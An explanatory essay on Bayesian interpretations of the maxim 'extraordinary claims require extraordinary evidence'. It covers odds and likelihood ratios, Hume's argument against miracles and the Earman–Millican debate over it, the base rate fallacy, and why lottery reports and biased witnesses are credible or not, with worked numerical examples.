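# Bayesian readings of "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" and their limits

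## What does "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" mean in terms of probability?

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is a maxim about how much support a surprising claim needs before anyone should accept it. Sceptics use it against reports of telepathy, alien visitors and miracles. Scientists sometimes use it against each other's hypotheses. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) cites two researchers who used it against the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid impact set off a cold period about 12,900 years ago. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the wording famous in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain* but, as Deming points out, never said what makes a claim or a piece of evidence extraordinary. Probability theory offers an answer. On a common reading, the maxim follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in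 the light of new information.

The idea is much older than Sagan. The Scottish philosopher Hume wrote in *Of Miracles* (1748) that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", and held that testimony loses force as the event it reports becomes more unusual. The French mathematician Laplace put the point in terms of probability in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), arguing that the less probable an event is, the more probable it is that the people who vouch for it are lying or mistaken, so the stronger the proof must be. In 1975 the sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof", and *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence* (Mullins, 2015) quotes his later statement that he based the phrase on Hume and Laplace. Sagan was using the version with "evidence" by 1977. *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole,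 2021) traces the general form of the wording back to Benjamin Bayly in 1708.

### Credence, odds and the likelihood ratio

The Bayesian approach treats belief as a matter of degree. A person's *credence* in a claim is their degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Their *prior* is their credence before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and their *posterior* is their credence afterwards. Both terms are relative to that evidence, so the posterior from one experiment serves as the prior for the next.

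The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard rule for updating credences on new evidence. A person first rules out every possibility that the evidence excludes, then scales up their credences in the remaining possibilities by the same factor until they add up to 1. If they were twice as confident in one remaining possibility as in another, they stay twice as confident.

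The arithmetic is easiest in *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5, so it has a 7/12 chance of winning and a 5/12 chance of losing. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The remaining term is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on the claim. A ratio of 10 means the evidence is ten times as probable if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

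Write H for the claim and E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Bayes' theorem, applied once to the claim and once to its denial, gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. This is a real convenience, because P(E) is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate. What remains is the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

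**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

### One two-headed coin in a million

Suppose a bag holds a million coins. One has heads on both sides, and the rest are fair. You draw a coin at random and start tossing it without inspecting it. The claim is that you drew the two-headed coin.

The prior probability that the coin is two-headed is one in a million, so the prior odds are 1 to 999,999. A two-headed coin is certain to come up heads, and a fair coin does so with probability 1/2, so one head gives a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 1/2, or 2. The tosses are independent given the type of coin, so their likelihood ratios multiply, and each further head doubles the odds. After twenty heads, the likelihood ratio is 2^20, or 1,048,576. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 1.05 to 1, a probability of just over 51%.

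| Heads in a row | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 999,999 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 to 977 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1 to 31 | 3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
| 27 | 134,217,728 | 134 to 1 | 99.3% |

Counting gives the same answer as the formula. If you toss every coin in the bag twenty times, the two-headed coin will show twenty heads. Each fair coin has slightly less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, and there are nearly a million of them, so on average 0.95 fair coins will also show twenty heads. The two-headed coin therefore makes up 1 part in 1.95, or 51%, of the coins that show twenty heads.

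A single tail would rule out the two-headed hypothesis, however many heads came before it. The probability of a tail under that hypothesis is zero, so the likelihood ratio and the posterior odds are also zero.

### Reading the maxim off the coin

On the Bayesian reading, an extraordinary claim is one with low prior odds, like the claim that this coin is the two-headed one. Extraordinary evidence is evidence with a likelihood ratio larger than the odds against the claim. If those odds are 999,999 to 1, the ratio must exceed 999,999 for the claim to become more probable than not. It takes twenty heads in a row to pass that threshold. Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* gives similar definitions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats the maxim as one that any reasonable logic of evidence should reflect.

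In the 1975 letter, which Daniel Loxton quotes in Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012), Truzzi imagined one witness who says that two men shook hands last Saturday and another who says that two men floated in the air. Suppose each witness is a hundred times more likely to give the report if it is true than if it is false. If the handshake had a 50% probability beforehand, the report raises it to 99%. If the odds against the floating men were a billion to one, the report reduces them to ten million to one. It can therefore be right to believe the first witness and doubt the second even if both are equally honest and have equally good eyesight.

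Evidence can also be strong and still leave a claim improbable. The *Bayes' Theorem* entry illustrates this with American mortality figures for the year 2000. People aged 75 or over made up 57% of those who died that year but only about 5.6% of those who survived it. Learning that a randomly chosen American was in that age group therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of the person having died, but raises the probability of death only from 0.9% to 8.2%. The person's age is good evidence of death, even though the person probably survived. Similarly, ten heads in a row from the bag of coins make the two-headed hypothesis a thousand times more probable but still leave it at one in a thousand. People who invoke the maxim sometimes talk as if evidence that fails to establish an extraordinary claim were no evidence at all, which does not follow from Bayes' theorem.

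A likelihood ratio can be very large only if its denominator, the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, is very small. The numerator, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, cannot exceed 1, so raising it from one half to certainty only doubles the ratio. For the ratio to reach a million, the evidence must have a probability of at most one in a million if the claim is false. Extraordinary evidence is therefore evidence that people would hardly ever see unless the claim were true, and this rarity matters much more than how well the claim predicts the evidence.

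Deming argues that extraordinary evidence is not a separate category and amounts to an extraordinarily large number of observations. The coin example supports the first part of this claim, since each head is ordinary evidence. But making many observations is only one way to get a high likelihood ratio. Turning the coin over and seeing a second head would be stronger evidence than twenty-seven tosses, because a fair coin has only one head, so you could see two only by mistake.

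### What the reading leaves open

The bag of coins is a tidy example partly because it specifies things that Bayes' theorem cannot. In other cases, the theorem does not determine whose prior to use, which alternatives to compare the claim with, or how high the posterior must be to justify belief or action.

Take the prior. With the coins, anybody can count. No such count exists for telepathy, and Bayesians disagree about what should replace it. According to the *Bayesian Epistemology* entry, subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is coherent, meaning that the person's credences fit together as probabilities should, while objective Bayesians also demand freedom from bias, for instance by spreading credence evenly over the possibilities where there is no reason to favour one. The choice can matter a great deal. Someone who thought that one coin in a thousand was two-headed would be 99.9%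 sure after the same twenty heads, and someone who thought it was one in a billion would be at 0.1%. Neither has made a mistake in applying the theorem. (Whether more shared evidence would bring them together is a further question.)

In *On the Extraordinary* (1978), Truzzi accepted that what surprises people depends on their background, and proposed that scientists measure extraordinariness against existing scientific theory instead. By this measure, telepathy is more extraordinary than Bigfoot, because telepathy would overturn much of psychology while a new species of ape would hardly change zoology. Yet Truzzi thought most scientists found Bigfoot harder to believe. Deming complains that Truzzi replaced one vague word, "extraordinary", with another, "unexpected". This seems a little unfair, since Truzzi named the theories that were to set the expectations. Still, his proposal can at best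 rank claims, and Bayes' theorem needs a number, or at least a range of numbers.

The likelihood ratio also has a gap, which is easier to miss. Its denominator is the probability of the evidence *if the claim is false*, and a claim can be false in many ways. In the bag example, the only alternative was a fair coin. Now suppose that ten of the million coins are weighted to land heads nine times in ten. A weighted coin has a 12% chance of twenty heads in a row, against one in a million for a fair coin, so the probability that you hold the two-headed coin after twenty heads drops from 51% to about 32%. After twenty-seven heads it is about 63%, down from over 99% in the earlier calculation. The run of heads has almost ruled out a fair coin, but much of the probability that the fair coins lost has gone to the weighted ones.

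Outside the coin example, nobody can be sure of having listed every rival hypothesis. According to the *Inductive Logic* entry, there is almost never a way to calculate how probable the evidence would be if every explanation proposed so far were wrong. A posterior calculated from the known alternatives is therefore an upper bound, since adding an unconsidered rival can lower it. Truzzi made a similar point about card-guessing experiments in parapsychology. The claim that someone scored far above chance is separate from the claim that telepathy explains the score. Even after excluding every ordinary explanation, a researcher would still have to weigh telepathy against the other extraordinary ones.

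Bayes' theorem doesn't specify how high the posterior must be for you to believe a claim. Twenty heads make the two-headed coin slightly more probable than not, but it would be odd to say that at 51% you simply *believe* the coin is two-headed. Many Bayesians consider it a secondary question when a credence is high enough to count as belief, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued for doing without that question.

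It is easier to set a threshold for acting on a claim, because that threshold depends on the stakes. Laplace's rule was to multiply each possible gain and loss by its probability and check that the gains at least equal the losses. Acting on a claim is therefore worthwhile when the posterior odds in its favour are at least the loss from being wrong divided by the gain from being right. Suppose you are considering accusing the owner of the bag of slipping you the two-headed coin, and a false accusation would lose you a hundred times what a correct one would gain you. You then need posterior odds of 100 to 1, which takes twenty-seven heads. Now suppose somebody offers you a bet that pays you one franc if the coin is fair but requires you to pay 5,000 francs if it is two-headed. After only ten heads, the chance of a two-headed coin is still about one in a thousand, but the bet is already not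 worth taking, because the expected loss is about five francs and the expected gain is just under one.

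## Does Hume's argument against miracles survive a Bayesian test?

Hume's essay *Of Miracles* is the best-known precursor of the maxim, and critics have tested it against probability theory since the 1760s. The philosopher of science John Earman gives the harshest modern verdict in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). He has no sympathy for Christian doctrine, but he argues that Hume's reasoning is mistaken except where it is trivial. Hume's defenders mostly reply that Earman has misread him. Both sides agree that a report of a miracle needs very strong support, but they dispute whether Hume showed anything more than that.

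### Hume's proof and his own maxim

Hume defined a miracle as "a violation of the laws of nature". People believe in a law of nature because they have experienced no exceptions to it. As far as they know, for example, everybody who has died has stayed dead. Hume called an argument from uniform experience a "proof", meaning that it leaves no room for doubt, and used "probability" for arguments from mixed experience. Since an event counts as a miracle only if uniform experience is evidence against it, he concluded that there is a full proof against every miracle.

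Hume weighs testimony on the other side. He held that we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that reports like theirs usually match the facts. A miracle report therefore sets one body of experience against another. If the witnesses are so good that their word would normally count as proof, there is "proof against proof", and the stronger one prevails.

Hume offered a "general maxim" for settling such contests. Testimony can establish a miracle only if it is "of such a kind, that its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event it reports. Even then, he added, you should subtract the force of the weaker evidence from that of the stronger and believe only as firmly as the remainder allows.

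In the second half of the essay, Hume argues that no actual testimony has met this standard, because people enjoy surprise and wonder, believers may lie for a holy cause, and most miracle stories come from ages that knew little science. He was not consistent about whether testimony could ever establish a miracle. In 1748 he wrote that testimony for a miracle could never possibly amount to a probability, and in 1768 he changed this to say that it never had. He allowed that people should believe in eight days of worldwide darkness if every nation's records agreed on it. Yet he said that no number of courtiers and physicians would persuade him that Queen Elizabeth had died, spent a month in her grave and returned to the throne.

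### Does uniform experience make a law certain?

Earman starts with Hume's "proof", which he takes to follow a simple rule that if you have examined enough cases and found no exception, the probability that the law holds everywhere is 1. The probability of a miracle is then zero, and no testimony could raise it, because prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them. Scientists do not reason like this. Physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons and nobody has ever seen one decay, but they still pay for experiments to look for it, which would be a waste of money if past observation had already made the answer certain.

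Two of Hume's contemporaries had a more careful account of induction. The minister Thomas Bayes left an essay on probability at his death, and his friend Richard Price published it in 1763. Bayes imagined an event with a fixed but unknown chance p of happening on each trial, and treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. For a given p, the probability of n successes in a row is p^n. The average of p^n over all values of p is 1/(n+1), and the average of p^(n+1) is 1/(n+2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next trial will succeed after n successes and no failures:

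**(n + 1) / (n + 2)**

This is the *rule of succession*, which is usually named after Laplace. It gives a probability of 2/3 after one success and 11/12 after ten. Price's example was a solid that lands on the same face a million times running, for which the rule gives 1,000,001/1,000,002. The probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, so an exception is always possible.

Under Bayes' assumption, after n successes in n trials, the probability that the next r trials will all succeed is (n+1)/(n+r+1), which shrinks towards zero as r grows. A law that covers infinitely many cases therefore has probability zero, however often people have confirmed it. Earman notes that this makes every such law certain to be violated. He blames the prior, and points out that Bayes' theorem also allows priors that give an exceptionless law a positive probability.

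Suppose you give the law a prior of one half and spread the other half evenly over the possible chances of success. A run of n successes is certain if the law holds and has probability 1/(n+1) otherwise, so the odds in favour of the law become n+1 to 1. After a million successes, the probability of an exception on the next trial is about one in a trillion. Under Bayes's own prior, it is about one in a million. The uniform experience is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

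The Hume scholar Peter Millican, in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, thinks a 1761 letter to the clergyman Hugh Blair shows that Hume did not take a "proof" to give probability 1. Hume told Blair that the proof against a miracle "implies no doubt", but also that such proofs come in degrees and that "when a weaker proof is opposed to a stronger, it is overcome". Nothing could overcome a probability of 1. William Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, adds that Hume considered no matter of fact certain, not even that the sun will rise tomorrow. But Vanderburgh goes too far when he says that a probability of zero would make a miracle a logical contradiction, since Bayes's prior gives zero to exceptionless laws, which are not contradictory.

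Millican complains that Earman leaves out the end of Hume's sentence to Blair. Earman does omit it on the page where he first states the charge, but he quotes it a few pages later and infers that if a proof is only a very high probability, a miracle differs in degree from a merely astonishing event. On his account, good enough testimony could then establish either.

So the charge is wrong about what Hume believed, but it is a sound objection to anyone who hopes to rule out miracles in advance. Hume was sometimes tempted to do this himself. Faced with many witnesses to miracles among the Jansenists, a Catholic movement, he wrote that the "absolute impossibility" of the events was enough to refute the reports.

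### The prince who disbelieved in ice

John Locke told a story about a king of Siam who enjoyed hearing about Europe from the Dutch ambassador. The ambassador said that water in his country sometimes became so hard that an elephant could walk on it. The king replied that he had believed the other strange things, but now he was sure the man was lying.

The story was well known and awkward for Hume, because the king's experience of liquid water was as uniform as anyone's experience of the dead staying dead. If uniform experience entitles us to reject every report of a resurrection, it seems to have entitled the king to reject every report of ice. Hume ignored the problem in his first edition. In 1750 he added an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost, and said that the prince "reasoned justly".

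Hume explained that ice went beyond the prince's experience but did not conflict with it. The prince had never seen water in a cold climate, so he could not know how it would behave there. Earman objects that every induction goes beyond the conditions observed so far, whether of place, time or temperature. The prince could not have known in advance that temperature was the one that mattered.

Requiring a miracle to contradict the experience of all mankind, and not just one prince's, does not help. The prince could learn what happened in Russia only from other people, and the question was whether to believe them. Besides, if our species arose in a hot part of Africa, all human experience once counted as evidence against the existence of ice.

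The prince's case is easy to work through with the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Suppose he begins with a credence of one in ten thousand that water can turn solid. He might have reason not to go lower, since he has seen molten metal harden as it cools. If a traveller's report is a hundred times more probable if ice exists than if it doesn't, his credence should rise to about 1%, so he is right to disbelieve the first report. A second report of the same strength, from somebody who could not have heard the first, would bring him to about even odds.

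Hume came close to this when he said the prince needed "very strong testimony". But the calculation works only because the prior is above zero, and we can then do a similar calculation for a resurrection. Hume's sensible verdict on the prince is therefore inconsistent with a proof against miracles that no testimony could overturn.

### Is Hume's maxim a truism?

Earman's next target is Hume's maxim itself. Write M for the miracle and t for the testimony that it happened. We already know that the witness has testified, he argues, so both of the probabilities that Hume compares should take the testimony into account. The probability of the event is then P(M | t), the probability that the testimony is false is P(not-M | t), and Hume's maxim requires that

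P(M | t) > P(not-M | t)

The two add up to 1, so this means that P(M | t) is more than one half. Hume's maxim then reduces to the tautology that, to make a miracle more probable than not, testimony must make the miracle more probable than not. In 1762 the Scottish minister George Campbell likewise called the maxim "a most certain truth, though at the same time the least significant".

Earman is just as dismissive of the slogan about extraordinary claims. The freethinker Peter Annet had already written in the 1740s that a history of an "extraordinary uncommon kind should have more than common proof", and everybody in the debate agreed. Some of Hume's opponents thought they had such proof. To show they were wrong, Hume needed to examine their evidence, but he never discussed the case at the centre of the controversy, the resurrection of Jesus.

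Earman also objects to the subtraction in the second half of Hume's maxim. P(M | t) already takes account of the evidence for and against the miracle, so subtracting something for the evidence against it counts that evidence twice.

Other readings make Hume's maxim say more. One comes from the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, whose 1991 paper Millican (1993), in *'Hume's Theorem' Concerning Miracles*, quotes and criticises. Sobel's condition is

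P(M) > P(t and not-M)

For testimony t to make a miracle M more probable than not, M must have been more probable beforehand than someone giving that testimony and being wrong. This follows from the laws of probability, because P(t and M) must then be greater than P(t and not-M), and P(M) is at least as large as P(t and M).

Worthless testimony can also pass the test. Millican imagines a fraud called Psychic Sam, who advertises predictions of a local lottery winner. You hold one of the 3,247 tickets sold, and Sam picks a number at random from the 9,999 that were available. Your chance of winning is 1 in 3,247, while the chance that Sam names your ticket and is wrong is less than 1 in 9,999. Sobel's condition therefore holds, but seeing your number in Sam's advertisement should not make you any more confident of winning. This is a problem for Hume, who meant his test to be sufficient for belief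 as well as necessary. He said that he would believe a witness who passed it "then, and not till then".

In 1993 Millican preferred to read Hume as stating the same near-tautology that Earman later arrived at, though he thought it a useful reminder rather than an embarrassment. He has since changed his mind about what Hume meant.

### An error rate against a base rate

The newer reading starts from Hume's phrase "of such a kind". Just before stating his maxim, Hume weighs the testimony "considered apart and in itself" against the improbability of the event. Millican takes this to mean that each kind of testimony has its own typical error rate, which depends on things like the number and character of the witnesses but not on what they report. Earman's version cannot include this error rate, because both of its probabilities already take all the evidence into account.

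Call the error rate f, and call the probability of the event, leaving the testimony aside, m. There are two ways for a positive report to come about:

- The event happens and the witness reports it correctly, with probability m × (1 − f).
- The event does not happen and the witness reports it anyway, with probability (1 − m) × f.

Once you have the report, the event is more probable than not only if the first of these is larger than the second:

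m − mf > f − mf

The term mf cancels, which leaves

**f < m**

The probability that the testimony is wrong, f, has to be lower than the prior probability of the event, m. If "more miraculous" means "less probable", this is Hume's maxim. It is not a tautology, because you can estimate f from the record of such witnesses and m separately from the frequency of such events.

Millican's illustration is a medical one. A genetic condition affects one person in a million. A test for it gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, both for people who have the condition and for people who don't. Fred tests positive. How worried should he be? Imagine testing a billion people:

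| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with the condition | 999 | 1 |
| 999,999,000 people without it | 999,999 | 998,999,001 |

Of the 1,000,998 people who test positive, 999 have the condition, so Fred's chance of having it is 1 in 1,002. The positive result has multiplied his odds by 999, but he is still almost certainly healthy. Hume's maxim gives the right answer at once, because the test is wrong one time in a thousand and the condition affects one person in a million, so f is far larger than m. The condition would have to affect more than one person in a thousand for a positive result to make it more likely than not.

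When Millican put the question to students and others, they typically answered 99.9%. Psychologists call this mistake the *base rate fallacy*. People focus on the accuracy of the evidence and forget how rare the condition is. Hume deserves some credit for warning against it more than two centuries before Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous.

The table also shows why Earman and Millican can read the same sentence differently. "The probability that the test is wrong" could mean the chance that the test misreports a given person (1 in 1,000) or the chance that Fred's positive result is mistaken (1,001 in 1,002). Earman uses the second figure, which you can't know until you have finished the calculation. Millican uses the first, so his version helps you do the calculation.

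### When the error rate depends on the report

Millican's derivation assumes that the witness is equally likely to be wrong whatever happens and whatever they report. A medical test can come close to this, but people seldom do. Someone looking across a foggy loch at twilight may not be equally likely to mistake a log for a monster and a monster for a log. Hume thought people's love of marvels made them prone to mistakes in one direction, so he did not really believe in a constant error rate.

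Another difficulty arises when a report can be wrong in several ways. Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, describes a newspaper that reports a daily draw with four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D, each a hundred times rarer than the one before. The newspaper is right 97% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to report any of the three other outcomes.

| Outcome reported | Probability of the outcome beforehand | Probability that the report is true |
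|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99.99% |
| B | 0.99% | 49% |
| C | 0.0099% | 0.95% |
| D | 0.000099% | less than 0.01% |

Hume was right that the same newspaper deserves less belief when it reports something rarer, but his maxim sets the threshold for belief too high. With an error rate of 3%, a report of B, which has a probability of only about 1%, already brings you to roughly even odds. This is because there are three wrong answers the newspaper could give when it makes a mistake, and it falsely names B only a third of the time. Under Hume's maxim, only outcomes with a probability above 3% could become believable. The maxim is therefore too strict by a factor of three here, and by far more in a large lottery, which was one of Price's objections.

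Millican concludes that Hume's maxim is false as it stands, and offers a replacement. Testimony can establish an improbable event only if a false report *of that particular event* would be even less probable than the event itself. To see why, let q be the probability that the witness would report M if it had not happened, and s the probability that they would report it if it had. M becomes more probable than not when s × m is greater than q × (1 − m), or in other words when

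q < m × s / (1 − m)

For a rare event, 1 − m is very close to 1, and s cannot exceed 1. So q must be smaller than m, or at most very slightly larger.

This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem again, with m/(1 − m) as the prior odds and s/q as the likelihood ratio. Earman derives the same inequality. In his example, the miracle has a prior probability of 10^−20, and a false report must be even rarer. Testimony from religious enthusiasts, who may be deceived or deceive others, will hardly ever meet this standard.

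The two critics therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether it amounts to an insight. Earman calls it a platitude in a useful quantitative form. That seems fair to the formula, but it understates the importance of the warning, because most people get Fred's result wrong even though it also follows from Bayes' theorem in one line.

### Did Hume mean mathematical probability at all?

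Vanderburgh rejects any Bayesian test of Hume's argument. Building on work by Dorothy Coleman, he argues that Hume's degrees of probability are not numbers between 0 and 1 and do not follow the rules of mathematical probability. A mathematical probability of 0 means that the evidence has disproved a claim, but on the scale that he and Coleman attribute to Hume, the lowest degree means only that the claim lacks proof. A claim and its denial can therefore both be near the bottom of that scale, whereas their mathematical probabilities must add up to 1.

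Lawyers had used a scale of this second kind for centuries. Roman and medieval courts normally required two witnesses or a notarised document for "full proof". Medieval commentators counted a single witness as a "half proof", which could convict only when combined with another half proof. Nobody assigned probabilities to full or half proofs. Modern courts still refuse to turn "beyond reasonable doubt" into a percentage, and Vanderburgh sees no reason to think they would do better with one. In a later book, *David Hume on Miracles, Evidence, and Probability* (2019), Vanderburgh traces Hume's account to this legal tradition.

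The strongest evidence for this view is the subtraction that Earman objects to. The probability of rolling a six is 1/6, and the probability of not rolling one is 5/6. Subtracting the smaller from the larger gives 4/6 against a six, which would wrongly leave 2/6 in favour. Either Hume made an elementary mistake or he was not doing this kind of arithmetic. He describes something more like a jury weighing one excellent witness against three mediocre ones. The two sides partly cancel out, and the jury ends up leaning one way without much confidence.

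Some evidence also supports Earman. After Price put the dispute in terms of numerical probabilities, Hume wrote to him that this was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", which he would be unlikely to say of a category mistake. Hume also told his readers to deduct the smaller *number* of experiments from the greater, which sounds like some sort of arithmetic.

If Vanderburgh is right about the history, his defence frees Hume from the charge of double counting, but it leaves no definite way to tell which of two "proofs" is stronger. Hume's maxim is of no use until somebody can do that. The defence would also mean that Hume was not an early Bayesian. The Bayesian reading of the maxim about extraordinary claims would then be a reconstruction of his thought, and would need its own justification.

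Stephen Nygaard also leans towards a non-mathematical reading, but argues that whether Hume had a formula in mind hardly matters in practice. A formula could help us judge miracle claims even if Hume never intended it, but Nygaard thinks none of the proposed formulas has done so. His verdict seems too harsh for medical tests, where both f and m are measurable. He has a point about miracles, where the arithmetic is easy but it is hard to find a value for m that both sides would accept.

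### How improbable is a miracle beforehand?

Hume thought that uniform experience supplied that value. In the published version of his chapter, Millican (2025) now considers this a more serious mistake than the technical flaw in Hume's maxim. Christians insist that the dead stay dead in the ordinary course of nature, because otherwise a resurrection would not be a miracle. They disagree with atheists about whether God ever overrides that course, and counting ordinary deaths cannot settle the disagreement.

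The point is easy to put in Bayesian terms. Let G be the claim that there is a God who sometimes intervenes. Then

P(M) = P(M | G) × P(G) + P(M | not-G) × P(not-G)

The record of ordinary deaths bears mainly on the second product. Suppose someone gives G a credence of one in ten and thinks there was a one in a thousand chance that such a God would raise this particular man. Their prior for the resurrection is then at least one in ten thousand, even if billions of other people have stayed dead. Someone who thinks G very improbable will have a far lower prior. Hume replied that we can learn how God acts only from the usual course of nature. Millican finds this unconvincing, since an intervention would by definition depart from that course. If the stars moved to spell out a verse from the Gospels, we could reasonably infer a purpose, however regular their motion had been until then.

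Believers in many incompatible religions have reported vast numbers of miracles, and not one has clearly survived critical scrutiny where that was possible. Millican thinks this is the real reason for rejecting miracle reports. Hume makes this argument in the second half of his essay, and it concerns the behaviour of witnesses much more than the laws of nature.

Even Earman, writing about alien abductions, says that he and Hume are "in partial agreement." Many Americans say that aliens have abducted them, but Earman doesn't believe it, and he says that hundreds of millions of witnesses would not change his mind. He can't consistently set his prior to zero, because he thinks that life may well exist on other planets and that some of it might be able to travel. Instead he doubts the witnesses. Their stories resemble each other because they have watched the same television programmes, and in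 an atmosphere of collective excitement people may be equally likely to report an event whether or not it happens. The likelihood ratio of such a report would then be 1, and he suspects the same of reports of religious miracles.

He insists that this is only his opinion, and that supporting it would take research into mass hysteria and the particular cases. He says that hard physical evidence, such as pieces of a flying saucer, would change his mind about the aliens. Excitement can't produce that kind of evidence, however many sincere reports it produces.

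## Why is a million-to-one lottery result easy to believe?

People believe reports of very improbable events every day, usually on the word of one newspaper or one stranger. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that improbable claims need special evidence. Bishop Joseph Butler noticed this in 1736, twelve years before Hume published his essay. He wrote that there is "a presumption of millions to one" against the story of Caesar, and a strong one against the most ordinary facts before you have any evidence for them, but that almost any evidence overcomes these presumptions.

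George Campbell and Richard Price used Butler's observation against Hume in the 1760s, in essays that Earman reprints. Campbell imagines living near a ferry that has crossed the river a thousand times and returned safely each time. A stranger tells him seriously that he has just watched it sink. Hume's method seems to require weighing two thousand safe crossings against a single report, but Campbell thinks anyone with common sense would take the report as good evidence that the boat was lost.

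Price imagines a newspaper that is right two times out of three and prints mostly uncommon news, such as a man reaching his hundredth year or a woman having triplets. If you reject nine such stories because each event is rarer than a false report, you treat the newspaper as if it were never right, even though it is right six times in nine. *Hume, Miracles and Lotteries* answers Sorensen and Hambourger, modern philosophers who revived this objection using lotteries.

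Millican adds the example of the 1967 Grand National. On 8 April, BBC radio could have announced that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider ridden by John Buckingham, had won after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. Suppose, ungenerously, that one such announcement in twenty contains a mistake. Before the race, a mistake was then far more probable than Foinavon winning in this way, so Hume's maxim implies that you should not have believed the announcer, even though everyone who did was right, and not by luck.

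Suppose an announcer who is wrong 5% of the time says that Foinavon, at odds of 100 to 1, has beaten forty other horses. Those odds give Foinavon about a 1% chance of winning. The probability that he wins and the announcer says so is 1% × 95%, or 0.95%. If a mistaken announcer is equally likely to name any of the losers, the probability that Foinavon loses and is named anyway is 99% × 5% × 1/40, or about 0.12%. The report is therefore about eight times as likely to be true as false, even though the announcer's error rate is five times the horse's chance of winning. Mentioning a pile-up at the 23rd fence makes the reported event rarer but the report more credible, because an announcer who had only mistaken the horse would be unlikely to invent a pile-up.

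### Working the lottery

The simplest version of the puzzle involves a lottery with a million tickets. A newspaper prints the correct winning number 99% of the time, and when it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the other 999,999 numbers. If you read in it that ticket 718,204 has won, how confident should you be that the report is correct?

If that ticket won, the probability of this report is 0.99. If it lost, two things had to go wrong. The newspaper had to make a mistake, which has a probability of 0.01, and it had to hit on 718,204 out of all the wrong numbers, which has a probability of 1 in 999,999. The likelihood ratio is therefore

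0.99 / (0.01 × 1/999,999) = 99 × 999,999, or about 99 million

The prior odds were 1 to 999,999, so the posterior odds are 99 to 1, a probability of 99%. The number of tickets cancels out. In a lottery with a billion tickets, any given result would be a thousand times less probable, but so would any given misprint, and you would still be 99% sure. This is what Price meant when he said that testimony "communicates its own probability" to the event.

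Suppose instead that the newspaper is still right 99% of the time, but every mistake names ticket 718,204, perhaps because the clerk who takes down the numbers is related to its owner. If the ticket lost, the probability of the report is now 0.01, so the likelihood ratio is only 99. The posterior odds that the ticket won are 99 to 999,999, or about 1 in 10,000. The ticket's prior chance of winning and the newspaper's accuracy haven't changed, but you would now be nearly certain that the ticket lost instead of nearly certain that it won.

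The clerk does not have to be so single-minded. The table shows what happens when only some of the mistakes favour this ticket.

| Share of mistakes that name ticket 718,204 | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 999,999 (spread evenly) | 99 million | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 990,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| All of them | 99 | 0.01% |

A bias that affects one mistake in ten thousand, and so one issue of the newspaper in a million, is enough to reduce the odds that the report is true to even. You could read the newspaper for a lifetime without noticing such a bias. The odds depend on how probable *this very report* would be if it were false, and you can't work that out from the improbability of the event or the newspaper's overall accuracy.

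Price missed half of this. He imagined a witness who is wrong one time in ten, and who reports that somebody drew a black ball at random from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. Price thought the report should make you 90% sure, as it would in a lottery. But in a thousand draws, the black ball comes up about ten times, and the witness correctly reports it nine times. A white ball comes up 990 times, and the witness calls it black 99 times. Only 9 of the 108 reports of a black ball are true, or 1 in 12. Because there are only two colours, every mistake about a white ball is a false report of a black one. Fred's medical test also had only two possible results, which is why Hume's maxim worked there and fails in a lottery.

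Earman says there is no general answer to whether a miracle report is more like a lottery result or a black ball. Suppose a witness says that a man walked on a lake. If the report is false, the witness might have misperceived an empty lake or seen a man held up by hidden wires, and each possibility would produce false reports at its own rate.

### Improbable is not the same as surprising

Price recognized that a reporter's motives could affect how believable a report is. He says we believe at once that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery, but hesitate if we hear it was number 1. Both numbers are equally likely to come up, but number 1 is the one somebody would choose if he wanted to impress us.

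In another of his examples, a man says that as he passed the Guildhall he heard the lottery officials draw his age, the day of the month and the year, one after another. We would scarcely believe him. If he told us only the numbers and we noticed the coincidence ourselves, we would have no special reason to doubt him. The draw is the same in both versions, but a man who hasn't noticed the coincidence can't have made it up for effect.

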